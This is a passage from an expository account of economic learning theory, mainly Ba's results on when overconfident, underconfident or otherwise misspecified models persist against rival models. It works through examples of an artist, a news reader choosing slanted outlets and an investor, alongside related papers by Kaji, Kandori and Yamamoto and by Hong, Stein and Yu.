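Ba adapted the artist from *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018). Their learner is certain of a wrong view of himself and never reconsiders it. According to Ba, they show that overconfidence and underconfidence both lead him to misjudge outside conditions and choose the wrong level of effort. Ba lets the learner compare models, and shows that overconfidence can then last but underconfidence often cannot.

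The general version replaces the artist's formula with any output function that meets a few assumptions. Output depends on effort, ability and outside conditions, plus normally distributed noise. Greater ability and better outside conditions both raise output, and effort has diminishing returns. Better outside conditions make additional effort more worthwhile, but greater ability does not. The learner chooses from a finite list of effort levels and is certain of a wrong value for his ability. For each effort level, his model contains a value of outside conditions that would explain the resulting output exactly.

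Under these assumptions, Ba proves that every level of overconfidence is locally robust. Underconfidence is locally robust when the artist's believed ability is just below his true ability. As believed ability falls further, intervals where underconfidence is not locally robust alternate with intervals where it is. By the equivalence theorem, the locally robust models can also survive against any rival, given a suitable prior.

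The proof is based on how a learner's estimate of outside conditions changes after he acts on it once. He chooses the effort that would be best if the estimate were right, then adopts the estimate that explains the resulting output. Plotting the new estimate against the old one gives a staircase, because small changes in the old estimate do not change his effort. A self-confirming equilibrium is a point where the staircase meets the diagonal, meaning that the new estimate equals the old one.

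For an overconfident learner the staircase rises, because a higher estimate leads to more effort, and more effort raises his estimate toward the truth. A rising staircase that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross on a flat step, where an estimate leads back to itself. An underconfident learner's staircase falls, so it can cross the diagonal in the middle of a drop. This happens to the artist who believes his talent is 0. Estimates just below 3.5 lead to an estimate of 4, those just above lead to 3, and no estimate leads back to itself.

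One can work out the intervals for the artist. If he believes that his talent is between 1/7 and 1, he settles on effort 1. At a believed talent of 0.5, for example, he infers a demand of 2.67, and effort 1 is best. He underrates himself, overrates the market and chooses the right effort, so his mistake costs him nothing. Between −2/7 and 1/7 there is no self-confirming equilibrium, and this is the gap that contains the artist with a believed talent of 0. Below −2/7 he can settle on effort 2, which earns him only 1 per period. (A negative talent would mean that his first efforts merely make up for his clumsiness. Ba's general conditions do not cover talents of 0 or less in this example, because higher demand would then fail to raise sales at effort 0, but the calculation is the same.)

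An overconfident artist always has at least one effort level he can settle on. He can settle on effort 1 if he puts his talent at 1.67 or less, and on effort 0 if he puts it at 1.33 or more. An artist who puts his talent at 1.5 could end up at either, depending on his prior and his early sales. Mild overconfidence can therefore be as harmless as mild underconfidence.

These intervals also show where the underconfident artist would end up if he revised his belief in small steps. Suppose he compares his believed talent of 0 only with a talent of 0.1. At the efforts he chooses, the best-fitting demand under the rival is about 3.26, which gives predictions of 3.59 and 6.86. Both are closer to the true sales of 4 and 6 than his own predictions of 3.5 and 7. The rival gains about 0.06 in log-likelihood per period, so the Bayes factor reaches 20 in about 50 periods. A talent of 0.1 is still inside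 the gap, so it would in turn lose to a slightly higher one. Once he believes his talent is 0.2, he can settle on the correct effort of 1 with an inferred demand of 3.33. He then has no further reason to revise, although he still greatly underestimates his talent.

How often underconfidence fails depends on details that have little to do with psychology, such as which effort levels the artist can choose. His sales rule out only the lowest seventh of the believed talents between 0 and 1. If he could choose his effort in steps of a quarter, the gap between −2/7 and 1/7 would be replaced by five narrower ones, spread between −0.59 and 0.81. A believed talent of 0 would no longer lie in a gap, so he could settle on effort 1.5 with an inferred demand of 3.33, expect sales of 5 and get exactly 5. His profit would be 2, although an effort of 0.75 would earn him 2.56.

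Dividing effort into finer steps moves the gaps but does not remove them. Their total length is 0.43 with three effort levels and 0.44 with quarter steps, and Ba proves in the online appendix that it stays above a positive bound however fine the steps are. The asymmetry between the two biases therefore does not depend on the artist having only three options, although whether a particular underconfident belief can last may depend on it.

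The assumption about what makes effort worthwhile matters more. Suppose sales were effort × talent + demand, so talent raised the return to effort and demand did not. The artist's effort would depend only on his opinion of his talent. He would choose the same effort in every period, and some value of demand would always explain his sales. Overconfidence and underconfidence would both be self-confirming at every level, and an artist who underrated himself could work too little forever. Ba's conditions exclude this case, but many occupations probably resemble it.

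Economists often attribute widespread overconfidence to the pleasure people take in thinking well of themselves. Ba offers the learning environment as another reason, and suggests that underconfidence needs less intervention because it corrects itself. The theorem supports this only when a person's belief lies inside the gaps and the person considers a suitable rival model. It also doesn't establish how common either bias should be.

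### Would harder work expose the error?

The overconfident artist could discover his mistake by working a little harder. Once a long spell at effort 0 has convinced him that demand is 1, he expects to sell 3 at effort 1 but would sell 4. With a variance of one, each such trial adds 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true model, so about six trials would raise the Bayes factor from 1 to 20. At effort 2 he would expect to sell 4 but would sell 6, and two trials would be enough on average.

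The long spell at effort 0 helps expose the artist's error, because exposing it takes enough sales at both effort levels to show that no single value of demand fits them. If he had spent only five periods at effort 0 before moving to effort 1 for good, he could have changed his estimate of demand to about 1.33 and explained nearly all his sales. The true model's log-likelihood would then exceed his model's by at most about 1.1, however long he continued.

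But he sees no reason to try. Under his model, effort 1 earns 1.5 when he could have 2, and he already feels sure of demand, so he doesn't expect to learn anything that would make up the difference.

Patience alone does not change this. Ba extends the theorem to learners who care about the future but assume that they will keep using their current model. Such a learner may experiment to find the right parameter value within the model, so fewer equilibria are p-absorbing. The overconfident artist's equilibrium still is, because he thinks he can already learn everything there is to know at effort 0. A learner who foresaw that she might change models would have a reason to run experiments that are pointless under her current model. Ba does not solve that case, but conjectures that fewer wrong models survive as such a learner becomes more patient.

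Outside pressure would make the artist abandon the wrong model. If a patron insisted on effort 1 once in every hundred periods, the true model would gain about 0.005 in log-likelihood per period on average, and the Bayes factor would rise from 1 to 20 in about 600 periods. If the requirement lasted forever, the artist would eventually switch, however high his threshold. The wrong model survives only if he is free to avoid effort 1, the one level that would both expose his mistake and give him a higher payoff.

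### Would it help to treat talent as unknown?

Admitting that he might be wrong about his talent may not correct the artist's mistake, even if his model then includes the truth. Suppose he considers two possibilities: a talent of 2 with a demand of 1, and a talent of 1 with a demand of 2. The second is true, so his model is correctly specified. If he gives the first a probability of 60 per cent, he expects an average demand of 1.4 and chooses effort 0. Both possibilities predict sales of 2 at that effort, so his beliefs never change and he makes the overconfident artist's mistake forever.

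This artist is short-sighted. He expects a period at effort 1 to cost him only 0.1 in profit, and he sees a 40 per cent chance that it would help him earn an extra 0.5 in every later period. If he cared about the future, he would try it. Patience might therefore help someone with a correct model learn the truth, though this example doesn't show that the two together guarantee it.

Two recent papers prove that they don't when the range of actions is continuous. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies someone who chooses a number x each period and observes an outcome equal to an intercept plus a slope times x, plus normal noise. She knows that the relationship is a straight line but not its intercept or slope. Her prior over the two is normal and rules out no combination of them, so her model is correctly specified.

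One of the paper's examples is a firm that chooses an amount x of advertising to reallocate, at a cost of x²/2. Its sales equal an intercept plus a slope times x. If the firm ignores the value of information, its best choice of x is its current estimate of the slope. Suppose the true intercept and slope are both 10. A firm that believes the intercept is 19 and the slope is 9 chooses x = 9, expects sales of 19 + 81 = 100 and gets 10 + 90 = 100. A firm that believes the intercept is −1 and the slope is 11 chooses x = 11, and both its expected and its actual sales are 120. If the intercept stands for ability, as it does in the paper's account of Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, the first firm is overconfident and the second underconfident. Both are in equilibrium, and both earn 59.5 after the cost of reallocation, when the best choice would earn 60.

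To tell the slope from the intercept, the firm has to vary x. It might seem certain to do so, because each new sales figure slightly changes its estimate of the slope and therefore its choice of x. With finitely many actions, a slightly different belief usually leads to the same choice, but here it leads to a slightly different one.

Such small movements in x provide little information about the slope. Each observation increases the precision of the slope estimate by roughly the square of the distance between the current x and the average of past values. A small revision changes x only slightly, and the square of a small number is much smaller still. Each revision therefore leads to less new information than the last, and the total information about the slope stays finite even though the firm collects data forever.

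Kaji and colleagues prove this for any rule that turns beliefs into actions and meets two conditions. The action must change smoothly with beliefs when the learner is nearly certain. It must also change when she revises the slope and the intercept together without changing her prediction at the current action. Complete learning has a prior probability of zero on the set of true coefficients where both conditions hold. For almost every pair of coefficients in that set, her estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability one.

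If the artist's prior is concentrated tightly enough around a wrong equilibrium, her belief stays nearby with probability arbitrarily close to one, even if she is not certain of anything at the start. Two people with the same preferences, model and prior can also end up with different errors, one overconfident and the other underconfident, merely because they saw different outcomes.

The conditions exclude some sensible behaviour. If someone always chooses x so that the predicted outcome hits a fixed target, she does not change x when a revision leaves the prediction unchanged, and complete learning can then be likely.

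Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study people who do value information and experiment as much as is worthwhile. They prove that an optimal policy fails in the same way for anyone who gives the future even slightly less weight than the present (any discount factor below one). The result covers all true coefficients that meet certain regularity conditions. If a rational decision maker is certain beforehand that the true coefficients meet these conditions, she knows from the start that her best plan will not reveal the true slope. She still follows it because, when she is nearly certain of the slope, the payoff she loses by running a small experiment and the value of what it would teach her both shrink with the square of the experiment's size, and that value is enough to keep her experimenting until she learns the whole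 truth only if she is infinitely patient.

The theorems prove that the final estimate is wrong but not that it is far off, and the example of the firm shows that the resulting loss can be small. The learner also never becomes certain of her wrong estimate, because she gathers only a finite amount of information about the slope, whereas Ba's artist never doubts his talent. The learner has only one model and never compares it with a rival, so these papers do not test whether switching would help.

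The artist's certainty about his talent is only part of his mistake. If he were open-minded about it, his model would be correct, but he would still need to vary his effort enough to separate his talent from the demand for his work. Kaji and colleagues note that their conclusion could change if information came from elsewhere, such as outside data, experiments that somebody else required, or competitors' actions.

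## A news reader who drops the correct model for a simpler wrong one

A model with a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium survives at some prior, but a learner may not start with such a prior. This is why the man with two tasks gave up his model, in which luck affects the risky first task but not the safe second one.

He started with even odds of good luck and a threshold of 1.1, so a first success was enough to make him switch to the true model. A first failure lowered the Bayes factor to about 0.83, but it also lowered his belief in good luck from 1/2 to 5/12, so he moved to the safe task.

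### Traps

His trouble is partly due to the low threshold. With a threshold of 20 and the same even odds, his model would survive at least one time in five. This is because he starts with a success half the time, and Ville's inequality then gives him at least a 40 per cent chance of never thinking bad luck more likely.

The safe task causes the rest. Suppose his threshold is 20 and he starts with only a 40 per cent belief in good luck. He chooses the safe task, which teaches him nothing about his luck. His model gives that task a success rate of 0.4, but the true rate is 0.5. This error lowers the model's log-likelihood by about 0.020 per period, so he drops the model after about 147 periods. As before, he could return to it only after a run of failures, and the same failures would lead him to choose the safe task again.

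Ba calls this a trap. At this prior, the man's model isn't even locally robust. A rival that differs only in giving the safe task a success rate of 0.401 would also lead him to choose that task. The Bayes factor in the rival's favour would grow very slowly but without limit, and he would eventually switch to the rival permanently.

A small change to the model removes the trap, for example if it gives the safe task a success rate of 0.41 when his luck is good and 0.39 when it is bad. Both rates are too low, but 0.41 is closer to the truth, so his results on the safe task gradually convince him that his luck is good. If he starts with a 40 per cent belief in good luck, he returns to the risky task after about 49 periods on average. By then the Bayes factor in favour of the true model is only about 3, and it levels off below 6 if he stays with the risky task.

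In the draft, Ba says that a model has no traps if it meets two conditions. First, different parameter values must lead to different predictions for every action. The man's original model fails this condition at the safe task. Second, at every p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium, the learner must consider all other actions strictly worse.

Ties between actions can also cause problems for a learner who switches models, as Ba shows with an example in the online appendix to the published article. The learner's model treats two actions as equally good at every belief, but it can be exactly right about only one of them, and the learner's tie-breaking rule selects that action only at certain beliefs. A learner with a single model can reach those beliefs. A switcher who tries the rival model even once makes an observation that multiplies her odds by a factor such as 51/71, and no later evidence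 can bring them back to a value at which the rule selects that action.

### How much prior weight a model needs

Ba proves that a model with no traps and at least one p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium is locally robust at every prior. The model's prior tightness is the total prior probability of the parameter values that support such equilibria. The model is globally robust at a given prior if and only if its prior tightness is at least 1/α.

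If the overconfident artist considers demands of 1, 1.33 and 1.5, only a demand of 1 supports an equilibrium. With a threshold of 20, his model is globally robust if and only if he gave that demand a prior probability of at least 5 per cent.

The condition is necessary because a learner whose model fails it can be made to switch by the following rival. The rival is her own model without the parameter values that support no such equilibrium, with the remaining weights scaled up in proportion and the truth added with a tiny weight. This rival is correctly specified, so she can keep her model only by settling into a self-confirming equilibrium. As she does, the values missing from the rival stop contributing to her model's likelihood. The Bayes factor then tends to roughly 1 divided by her prior tightness, or more, which is above α, so she switches.

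Proving that the condition is sufficient is harder, because the learner may begin with actions whose outcomes her model predicts wrongly. The Bayes factor can then rise above the limit that her prior would otherwise impose. Ba shows that if there are no traps, there is always some finite run of outcomes that leads her to an equilibrium while she is still using her model. The run may be very unlikely, but persistence only requires that its probability be positive.

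A model is therefore globally robust at every prior exactly when each of its parameter values supports a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. Its prior tightness is then 1 however the learner distributes her belief. If even one value supports no such equilibrium, the tightness falls below 1/α when the learner puts nearly all her prior on that value. Ba also finds that, among models without traps, only those that are globally robust at every prior survive when α is exactly 1, meaning that the learner switches as soon as a rival has the slightest advantage.

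Wrong models can satisfy this requirement more easily than correct ones. A correct model contains a parameter value that is right about every action. If the model has no traps, every other value is wrong about every action and so supports no self-confirming equilibrium. The true model, which has only one value, is therefore the only correct model without traps that is globally robust at every prior. In a wrong model, however, different values can be right about different actions.

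### Three news outlets

Ba illustrates this with a reader who chooses a left-wing, a neutral or a right-wing news outlet in each period. Each story is good either for the left or for the right. The share that is good for the left is 60 per cent in the left state, 50 per cent in the neutral state and 40 per cent in the right state. The true state is neutral. The neutral outlet reports the share of stories that are good for the left accurately, the left-wing outlet overstates it by ten percentage points, and the right-wing outlet understates it by ten.

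The reader might use a correct model, which allows all three states and accounts for the slant. Or she might use a wrong one, which allows only the two extreme states and underrates the slant. Ba's draft gives these predictions for the share of left-friendly stories:

| Outlet | Actual share | Correct model: left state | Correct model: neutral state | Correct model: right state | Wrong model: left state | Wrong model: right state |
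|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Neutral | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose a reader with the wrong model is sure of the left state and reads the left outlet. She expects 60 per cent of its stories to favour the left, and 60 per cent do. She attributes the outlet's slant to the world, so her two mistakes cancel out. A reader who is sure of the right state and reads the right outlet makes the same mistakes in the opposite direction, and her predictions are also exactly right.

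For these to be equilibria, each reader must also prefer the outlet that matches her belief. Ba's online appendix gives preferences that have this effect. The left outlet is worth the share of left-friendly stories in the world, the right outlet is worth the share of right-friendly ones, and the neutral outlet is worth a constant between 0.5 and 0.6. If the constant is 0.54, a reader with the wrong model chooses the left outlet when she thinks the left state is more than 70 per cent likely, the right outlet when she thinks it is less than 30 per cent likely, and the neutral outlet in between. The true share is 50 per cent, so the neutral outlet would be best for her. Ba's results hold even if the reader never observes this part of her payoff.

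Both parameter values of the wrong model therefore support a strict self-confirming equilibrium. By the fixed-prior theorem, the wrong model is globally robust at every prior if it has no traps. The correct model is globally robust only if the reader gave the neutral state a prior probability of at least 1/α.

### An undecided reader

However, the draft's numbers do create a trap. Under the wrong model, half of the neutral outlet's stories favour the left in either state, so a reader who gives the two states even odds would read that outlet forever and learn nothing about the state. Her wrong model would survive because half of the outlet's stories do favour the left, as it predicts. But she would never become partisan, and she would always read the best outlet for her.

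The appendix to the published article uses general parameters instead of these numbers. Ba's no-trap condition in that appendix does not allow two parameter values to both predict the truth for the same action, as they do at the draft's neutral outlet. One step of a proof in the appendix also uses a run of stories to move an undecided reader to one extreme, which can work only if she thinks the neutral outlet's stories reveal something about the state.

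Suppose instead that she trusts the neutral outlet to report accurately. She then expects 60 per cent of its stories to be left-friendly in the left state and 40 per cent in the right state. Each left-friendly story multiplies her odds on the left state by 1.5, and each right-friendly one divides them by 1.5. The two kinds are in fact equally common, so her belief follows a random walk, like that of the learner in Berk's coin example, but hers stops when the odds are lopsided enough for her to change outlets. If she starts at even odds, she changes once one kind of story leads by three, which takes nine stories on average.

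If left-friendly stories take the lead, she moves to the left outlet. There her model's left state is exactly right, so the stories tend to strengthen her belief in it. She has at least a 30 per cent chance of staying with that outlet forever. Otherwise she returns to the neutral outlet, and the process repeats until she settles at one extreme or the other.

Two readers with the same even prior, the same preferences and the same wrong model can therefore end up on opposite sides. By symmetry, each is equally likely to end up on the left or the right. Neither would have much reason to switch to the true model. If a reader moves to the left outlet after six left-friendly stories and three right-friendly ones, the Bayes factor in favour of the true model is about 1.01 then and tends to about 1.3 if she stays.

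*Learning News Bias* (2023) also finds that misjudging the bias of some sources polarizes behaviour. The reader in its model is learning about other, lesser-known sources. She always benefits when those sources become more accurate, for instance through fact-checking, but she does not always benefit when the sources whose bias she misjudges do.

In Ba's example, prior weight on both extreme states counts towards tightness, even though the reader ends up believing in only one. Suppose her threshold for switching is just 1.25 and she gives the left state a prior of 75 per cent. If she read only the left outlet, the Bayes factor in favour of the truth would tend to 1/0.75, or 1.33, and she would switch. But about one time in a hundred, her first six stories all favour the right. She moves to the neutral outlet after two of them and to the right outlet after four more. Under the wrong model,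 the right state predicted this run better than the truth did, and the model keeps that advantage. If she stays at the right outlet, the Bayes factor never exceeds 1.24, so she doesn't switch.

Both equilibria depend on the coincidence that the reader underrates the slant by exactly the amount that offsets her mistake about the world. The artist could adjust his estimate of demand until it fitted his sales, but the reader's model has nothing comparable to adjust. If she expected 61 per cent left-friendly stories from the left outlet in the left state, that equilibrium would no longer be self-confirming, and a matching error about the right outlet would rule out the other equilibrium. She would then eventually abandon the model for the true one, but this would again be slow. The model would lose only about 0.0002 in log-likelihood per story at the left outlet, so the Bayes factor would take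 about 14,300 stories to reach 20, or nearly four years at ten stories a day.

### From the correct model to the wrong one

Even a reader who starts with the correct model can end up with the wrong one if it is the rival. In the draft, Ba proves that this happens with positive probability whenever the reader's prior on the neutral state is below 1/α. With a switching threshold of α = 20, the result applies only to a reader who gave the neutral state, which is the true one, less than a 5 per cent chance. It would not apply to a reader who considered the three states equally likely, because her prior would be one third.

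The proof in the online appendix shows that as the correct model's prior concentrates on either extreme state, the probability that the wrong model eventually replaces it tends to 1.

Ba begins with a reader who is completely certain of the left state within the correct model. She reads the left outlet and expects 70 per cent of its stories to be left-friendly, but only 60 per cent are. With probability one, she eventually switches to the wrong model. Each time she does, she has at least some fixed chance of settling into one of its equilibria and never returning to the correct model, so she can't alternate between the two forever. A continuity argument extends the result to readers who are almost certain.

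In one possible case, a reader's correct model gives the left state a prior of 98 per cent and the other two states 1 per cent each. Her wrong model has an even prior, and her threshold is 20. She starts with the left outlet and sees fewer left-friendly stories than she expected. Because her model is correct, she begins to learn from this and slowly raises her belief in the neutral state.

She does not finish learning under the correct model. The wrong model can explain the same stories without a neutral state, and its prior for the explanation that fits was 50 per cent, while the correct model's prior for its own was only 1 per cent. On a typical run, the Bayes factor in favour of the wrong model reaches 20 after about 185 stories. At that point, she gives the neutral state a probability of about 39 per cent. She then switches to the wrong model, which has no neutral state, and within it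 she is about 98 per cent sure of the left state.

The number of stories varies widely from run to run, but the order of events hardly varies, because the Bayes factor and her belief in the neutral state depend on the same tally of stories. After the switch, she has a more than 90 per cent chance of keeping the wrong model and reading the left outlet forever. The Bayes factor then tends to 50, and she would return to the correct model only if it fell below 0.05.

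With a higher threshold, she could have kept the correct model. If the threshold were 100, she would typically still hold that model when her belief in the neutral state passed 60 per cent, after about 220 stories, with the Bayes factor at about 30. She would then prefer the neutral outlet, where half of the stories favour the left. The wrong model predicts 60 or 40 per cent there, which is wrong in either state, so the Bayes factor would tend to fall from then on. With the lower threshold, she dropped the correct model before she reached the outlet whose stories would have supported it.

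A low switching threshold makes it easier to leave a wrong model, but also to leave a correct one because of noise or an unlucky prior. The learner may then never return to the correct model if the wrong one leads them to data that it predicts perfectly. A higher threshold lets every model with a suitable equilibrium survive at more priors, including wrong models such as the overconfident artist's.

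### Does more data help the complex model?

In *Competing Models*, by Montiel Olea, Ortoleva, Pai and Prat (2022), a simple model's advantage disappears as evidence accumulates. As Ba describes their setting, agents use different models to predict data they do not influence, and they bid in an auction according to how accurate they think their predictions are. A model with few variables may fit poorly, but it leaves less to estimate. With little data, the estimation error of a model with many variables can outweigh its better fit, so the simple model has an advantage.

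Suppose ten extra variables would reduce the average squared prediction error by 0.05 if their coefficients were known. With noise of variance 1, estimating ten coefficients from n observations adds about 10/n to the error. The extra variables therefore make predictions worse with fewer than about 200 observations and better with more.

The bidders look at how well they can predict now, so their early ignorance stops mattering once they have learned. The news reader compares models by a Bayes factor, in which, as the worker's case showed, poor early forecasts always count. The correct model fell far behind because it gave the neutral state a prior of only 1 per cent, and it would not catch up however many more stories she read at the left outlet.

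This penalty alone would not make the reader keep a wrong model permanently. If she could not choose an outlet and received stories from all three in turn, neither extreme state in the wrong model could predict all of them. The wrong model's log-likelihood would keep falling relative to the correct model's, and she would eventually return to the correct model whatever its prior. In fact she never returns, because the wrong model leads her to read the one outlet it predicts perfectly, and more stories from that outlet cannot correct her.

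## An investor who considers too few rivals, or too many

The news reader's wrong model survived because its predictions were exactly right for the outlet she read. A model that makes obvious errors can also survive if every rival the learner considers makes the same errors.

In her draft, Ba gives the example of an investor who decides in each period which of several stocks to hold. The investor assumes that all stocks have the same average return and the same variance, and that their returns are uncorrelated. She learns the average and the variance from the data. In fact each stock has its own average and variance, and the returns may move together. She sees every stock's return whether or not she holds it, so her choices can't hide the evidence from her. (In an earlier version of the paper, Ba studies investors whose choices do hide it. Extreme pessimists stay out of the market and keep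 their pessimism, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth.)

Whether this investor keeps her model depends on which assumptions she is willing to question. She might ask only whether the whole market is more volatile than she thought. She might let each stock have its own average return and variance but still treat the returns as uncorrelated. Or she might allow correlations too, and keep only the assumption that returns are normally distributed.

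### Robustness within a family

Ba represents each of these attitudes with a family of models. Each family is built from a large set of parameter values, and every model in the family uses finitely many of them. A parameter value fixes the distribution of outcomes for every action. Ba says a model has constrained local robustness if it persists against every rival in the family whose parameter values and prior are close enough to its own.

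The investor's model belongs to all three families because one can rewrite its single average as a list of equal averages, and its missing correlations as correlations of zero. Rewriting the model this way doesn't change its predictions, but it does change which rivals count as its neighbours.

Ba does not give numbers for the example, but a case with two stocks shows how much the family matters. Suppose each stock has an average return of 0.6 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The investor's list of parameter values includes the correct average and variance. Under Ba's utility function, a portfolio is worth its average return minus half its variance. She thinks one stock is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the pair, with a variance of 2, is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so she buys both. But the correlation raises the pair's variance to 3, so the pair is worth 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3,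 and she would do better to hold nothing.

If she questions only the averages and variances, she keeps her model, because her current values fit better than those of any other uncorrelated model. If she also considers correlations, she drops it. A rival with the correct correlation gains about 0.14 in log-likelihood per period, so the Bayes factor reaches 20 after about 21 periods. Even with a rival whose correlation is 0.05, it reaches 20 after about 126 periods.

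If the rival models were unrestricted, the investor would also drop her model for a nearby one that mixes a little of the truth into its predictions. But that mixture is correlated, so it is not in the family of uncorrelated models.

A model can therefore survive within a family at a Berk–Nash equilibrium that is not self-confirming, but only if its best-fitting parameter values fit at least as well as any nearby values in the rest of the family. This requirement gets stricter as the family grows, and when the family includes all models, only a self-confirming equilibrium meets it.

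A wrong model can lose to a rival even when the learner considers only a restricted family of rivals. The seller in the first section allowed intercepts only up to 40, and her best-fitting line predicted sales of 33.3 and 6.7 at her two prices. Suppose the only rivals she considers are other straight lines. A line with an intercept of 40.2 and a slope of 3.4 predicts 33.4 and 6.2, which is closer to the true 34 and 2 at both prices. Her model is wrong because of her limit on the intercept, and raising that limit slightly improves the fit.

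### A model that underestimates the noise

Now suppose that a single stock's returns have a variance of 4, but every model the investor considers fixes the variance at 1 and allows only the mean to differ. The true mean fits best within this family, so a model that contains it beats any rival that doesn't. But its log-likelihood per observation is lower than the truth's by

½ × (4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81.

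If she considered a rival with the correct variance, the Bayes factor in its favor would reach 20 in about four observations and one million in about 17. A rival that treats the variance as unknown would need slightly longer. For example, giving equal weight to ten variances, including 4, would lower its log Bayes factor by at most ln 10, or 2.3, which about three more observations would make up. Even a rival that raised the variance only from 1 to 1.1 would reach 20 in about 22 observations. But none of these comparisons affects her as long as she never questions the variance, even though returns keep landing much further from the mean than her model predicts.

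Her model also makes random noise look like strong evidence about the mean. For the worker who started with the true model, each observation left the expected Bayes factor in favour of a rival unchanged, so Ville's inequality limited the chance of leaving that model to 1/α. This investor's best model has the wrong variance, so the inequality does not apply directly. If a rival's mean differs from the true one by δ, each observation multiplies the expected Bayes factor by exp(1.5 × δ²), which is more than 1, even though the rival fits worse on average. This happens because occasional extreme returns count as very strong evidence under a model with a variance of 1.

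### Local dominance

To deal with this problem, Ba adapts a condition from Frick, Iijima and Ishii. She raises the likelihood ratio between a nearby parameter value and the best-fitting one to some positive power d. A model is locally dominant if, for some d, the expected value of the result is at most 1 for every nearby value in the family and every action in the equilibrium. In the investor's case, the expected value is

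exp(2 × δ² × d × (d − ¼)),

which is exactly 1 when d is ¼. The fourth root of the Bayes factor is therefore a fair game. The Bayes factor exceeds 20 only when its fourth root exceeds 2.11, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/2.11, or 47 per cent. For a rival very close to the true mean, the actual chance is almost that high. The investor would later return to the better mean, but she is far more likely to leave it for a while than she would be with the correct variance, when the limit is 5 per cent.

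Local dominance is stronger than having the lowest KL divergence nearby, partly because it rules out ties. If a neighbour makes different predictions but fits equally well on average, the logarithm of the Bayes factor does not tend to rise or fall. Like the belief in Berk's coin example, it crosses every threshold in both directions infinitely often. The learner then switches between the two models forever, so the original model does not persist, even though no neighbour has a lower KL divergence.

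Ba proves that a model is robust within a family, for at least one prior, if it is locally dominant at a p-absorbing Berk–Nash equilibrium with a single action. If the model also has no traps, it is robust at every prior. The result needs further conditions when the equilibrium mixes several actions, because the best-fitting parameter values can change with how often the learner takes each action.

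Ba proves less in the other direction. A robust model must have a p-absorbing Berk–Nash equilibrium where no neighbour in the family has a lower KL divergence, but her main proof assumes that a single-model learner eventually settles on one action from any prior. Ba extends the result to learners who have only two actions, and to learners who keep changing actions but use each one with a stable long-run frequency. When behaviour does not settle even in this sense, a model can persist without meeting the condition, and Ba does not characterize these cases in general. She notes that behaviour settles in most of the wrong models that economists have studied, though usually because those economists made specific assumptions to ensure it.

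### Normal science

Ba motivates restricted families with Thomas Kuhn's account of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn calls normal science, researchers work within an accepted paradigm, and only a revolution replaces it. Ba quotes Kuhn's remark that normal science often holds back fundamentally new ideas because they threaten its basic commitments. The investor does normal science when she adjusts the mean but keeps the variance fixed.

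Kuhn also thought that a paradigm affects what people notice. Hong, Stein and Yu (2007), in *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts*, recount one of his examples, an experiment by Bruner and Postman. Subjects could identify ordinary playing cards after seeing them for an instant, but struggled with a red six of spades even when they saw it for about ten times as long. Once they knew that such cards existed, they identified them as easily as ordinary ones. Ba's learner, by contrast, records every outcome correctly.

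The investor can tell that her model fits badly only by comparing it with a rival. In Kuhn's account, scientists enter a crisis when they find anomalies that their paradigm can't explain, and the crisis then leads them to a new paradigm. But the investor could see returns far outside her predicted range for years without entering a crisis, because she would never consider a rival that explained them.

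### Investors with two simple models

Hong, Stein and Yu apply Kuhn's idea to the stock market. In their theory, a stock's dividend is the sum of two publicly known numbers, A and B, plus noise. Both numbers change gradually. A single investor represents the whole market, and she believes that dividends depend on A alone or on B alone. She gives no probability to the truth that both matter.

She starts with one of the two models and uses only that model to forecast dividends. Each period she updates the probability that this model, rather than the other, is right, and she switches when the probability falls below a critical value h. If h is 5 per cent and she began with even odds, she switches when the evidence favours the other model by more than 19 to 1, which is Ba's rule with a threshold of 19. Hong and colleagues suggest that h should be small, because psychologists have found that people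 resist giving up their theories.

An investor who can compare two models on all the data should arguably be able to use both numbers in a forecast. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that she has to forecast constantly, which calls for a simple method, whereas she can review her choice of model once in a long while, perhaps with help from the press or other investors.

The evidence favours the model that uses whichever number is currently further from zero, because leaving that number out causes larger errors. On average it moves the log odds towards the B model by (B² − A²) / (2 × the noise variance) per period. Hong and colleagues assume that A and B are equally variable, so neither model has an advantage in the long run, and the investor never settles permanently on either. As with Berk's coin, she is nearly certain of one model most of the time, and her switches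 become rarer as evidence accumulates. In a variant of the theory, she thinks that dividends sometimes change from one rule to the other, so she gives old evidence less weight, and her switches remain common.

If A were more variable than B, the investor would permanently favor the A model, even though it is wrong. If she also considered the correct model, she would quickly switch to it. When B varies as much as the noise does, the correct model's log-likelihood advantage over the A model grows by an average of 0.5 per period, so the Bayes factor reaches 20 in about six periods.

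In the theory, an investor who always used the A model would repeat the same mistake. When B is high, dividends would keep exceeding her forecasts, so good stock returns would tend to follow good returns, a pattern known as momentum. But the level of the stock price would not help predict returns.

Switching models can take the price from too high to too low. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent and A and B each lose a tenth of their value per period on average. Prices are then five times the forecast of the next dividend, with both measured relative to their normal levels. If A is 1 and B is −2, an investor with the A model values the stock at 5 above normal. Dividends then fall short of her forecasts, and the evidence for the B model grows. When she switches, the price falls to 10 below normal. The correct value, which takes both A and B into account, is 5 below normal.

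Expensive stocks therefore tend to have lower returns later, and cheap stocks higher ones. The effect is strongest for expensive stocks with recent disappointments and cheap stocks with recent good surprises, because investors are then most likely to switch models. Such stocks should also have more volatile returns, and for the expensive ones a large fall is more likely than an equally large rise. After a switch, observers may explain the new price by facts that had been in the company's annual reports for years. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with the history of Amazon, and they find support for several of these predictions in stock-market data.

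The predictions are similar if investors have different thresholds and switch one after another. In a related theory by Branch and Evans (2010), investors also use forecasting models that leave something out, but equilibrium determines the choice of model and its parameters together. Several equilibria can exist even if investors choose only the most profitable models, and the market can move between them as investors learn.

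### How many rivals drive out the truth

An investor could avoid all these mistakes by considering more rivals, including some that don't share her basic assumptions. But a learner who considers many rivals at once may abandon even the true model, because one of them is likely to fit her early data well by luck.

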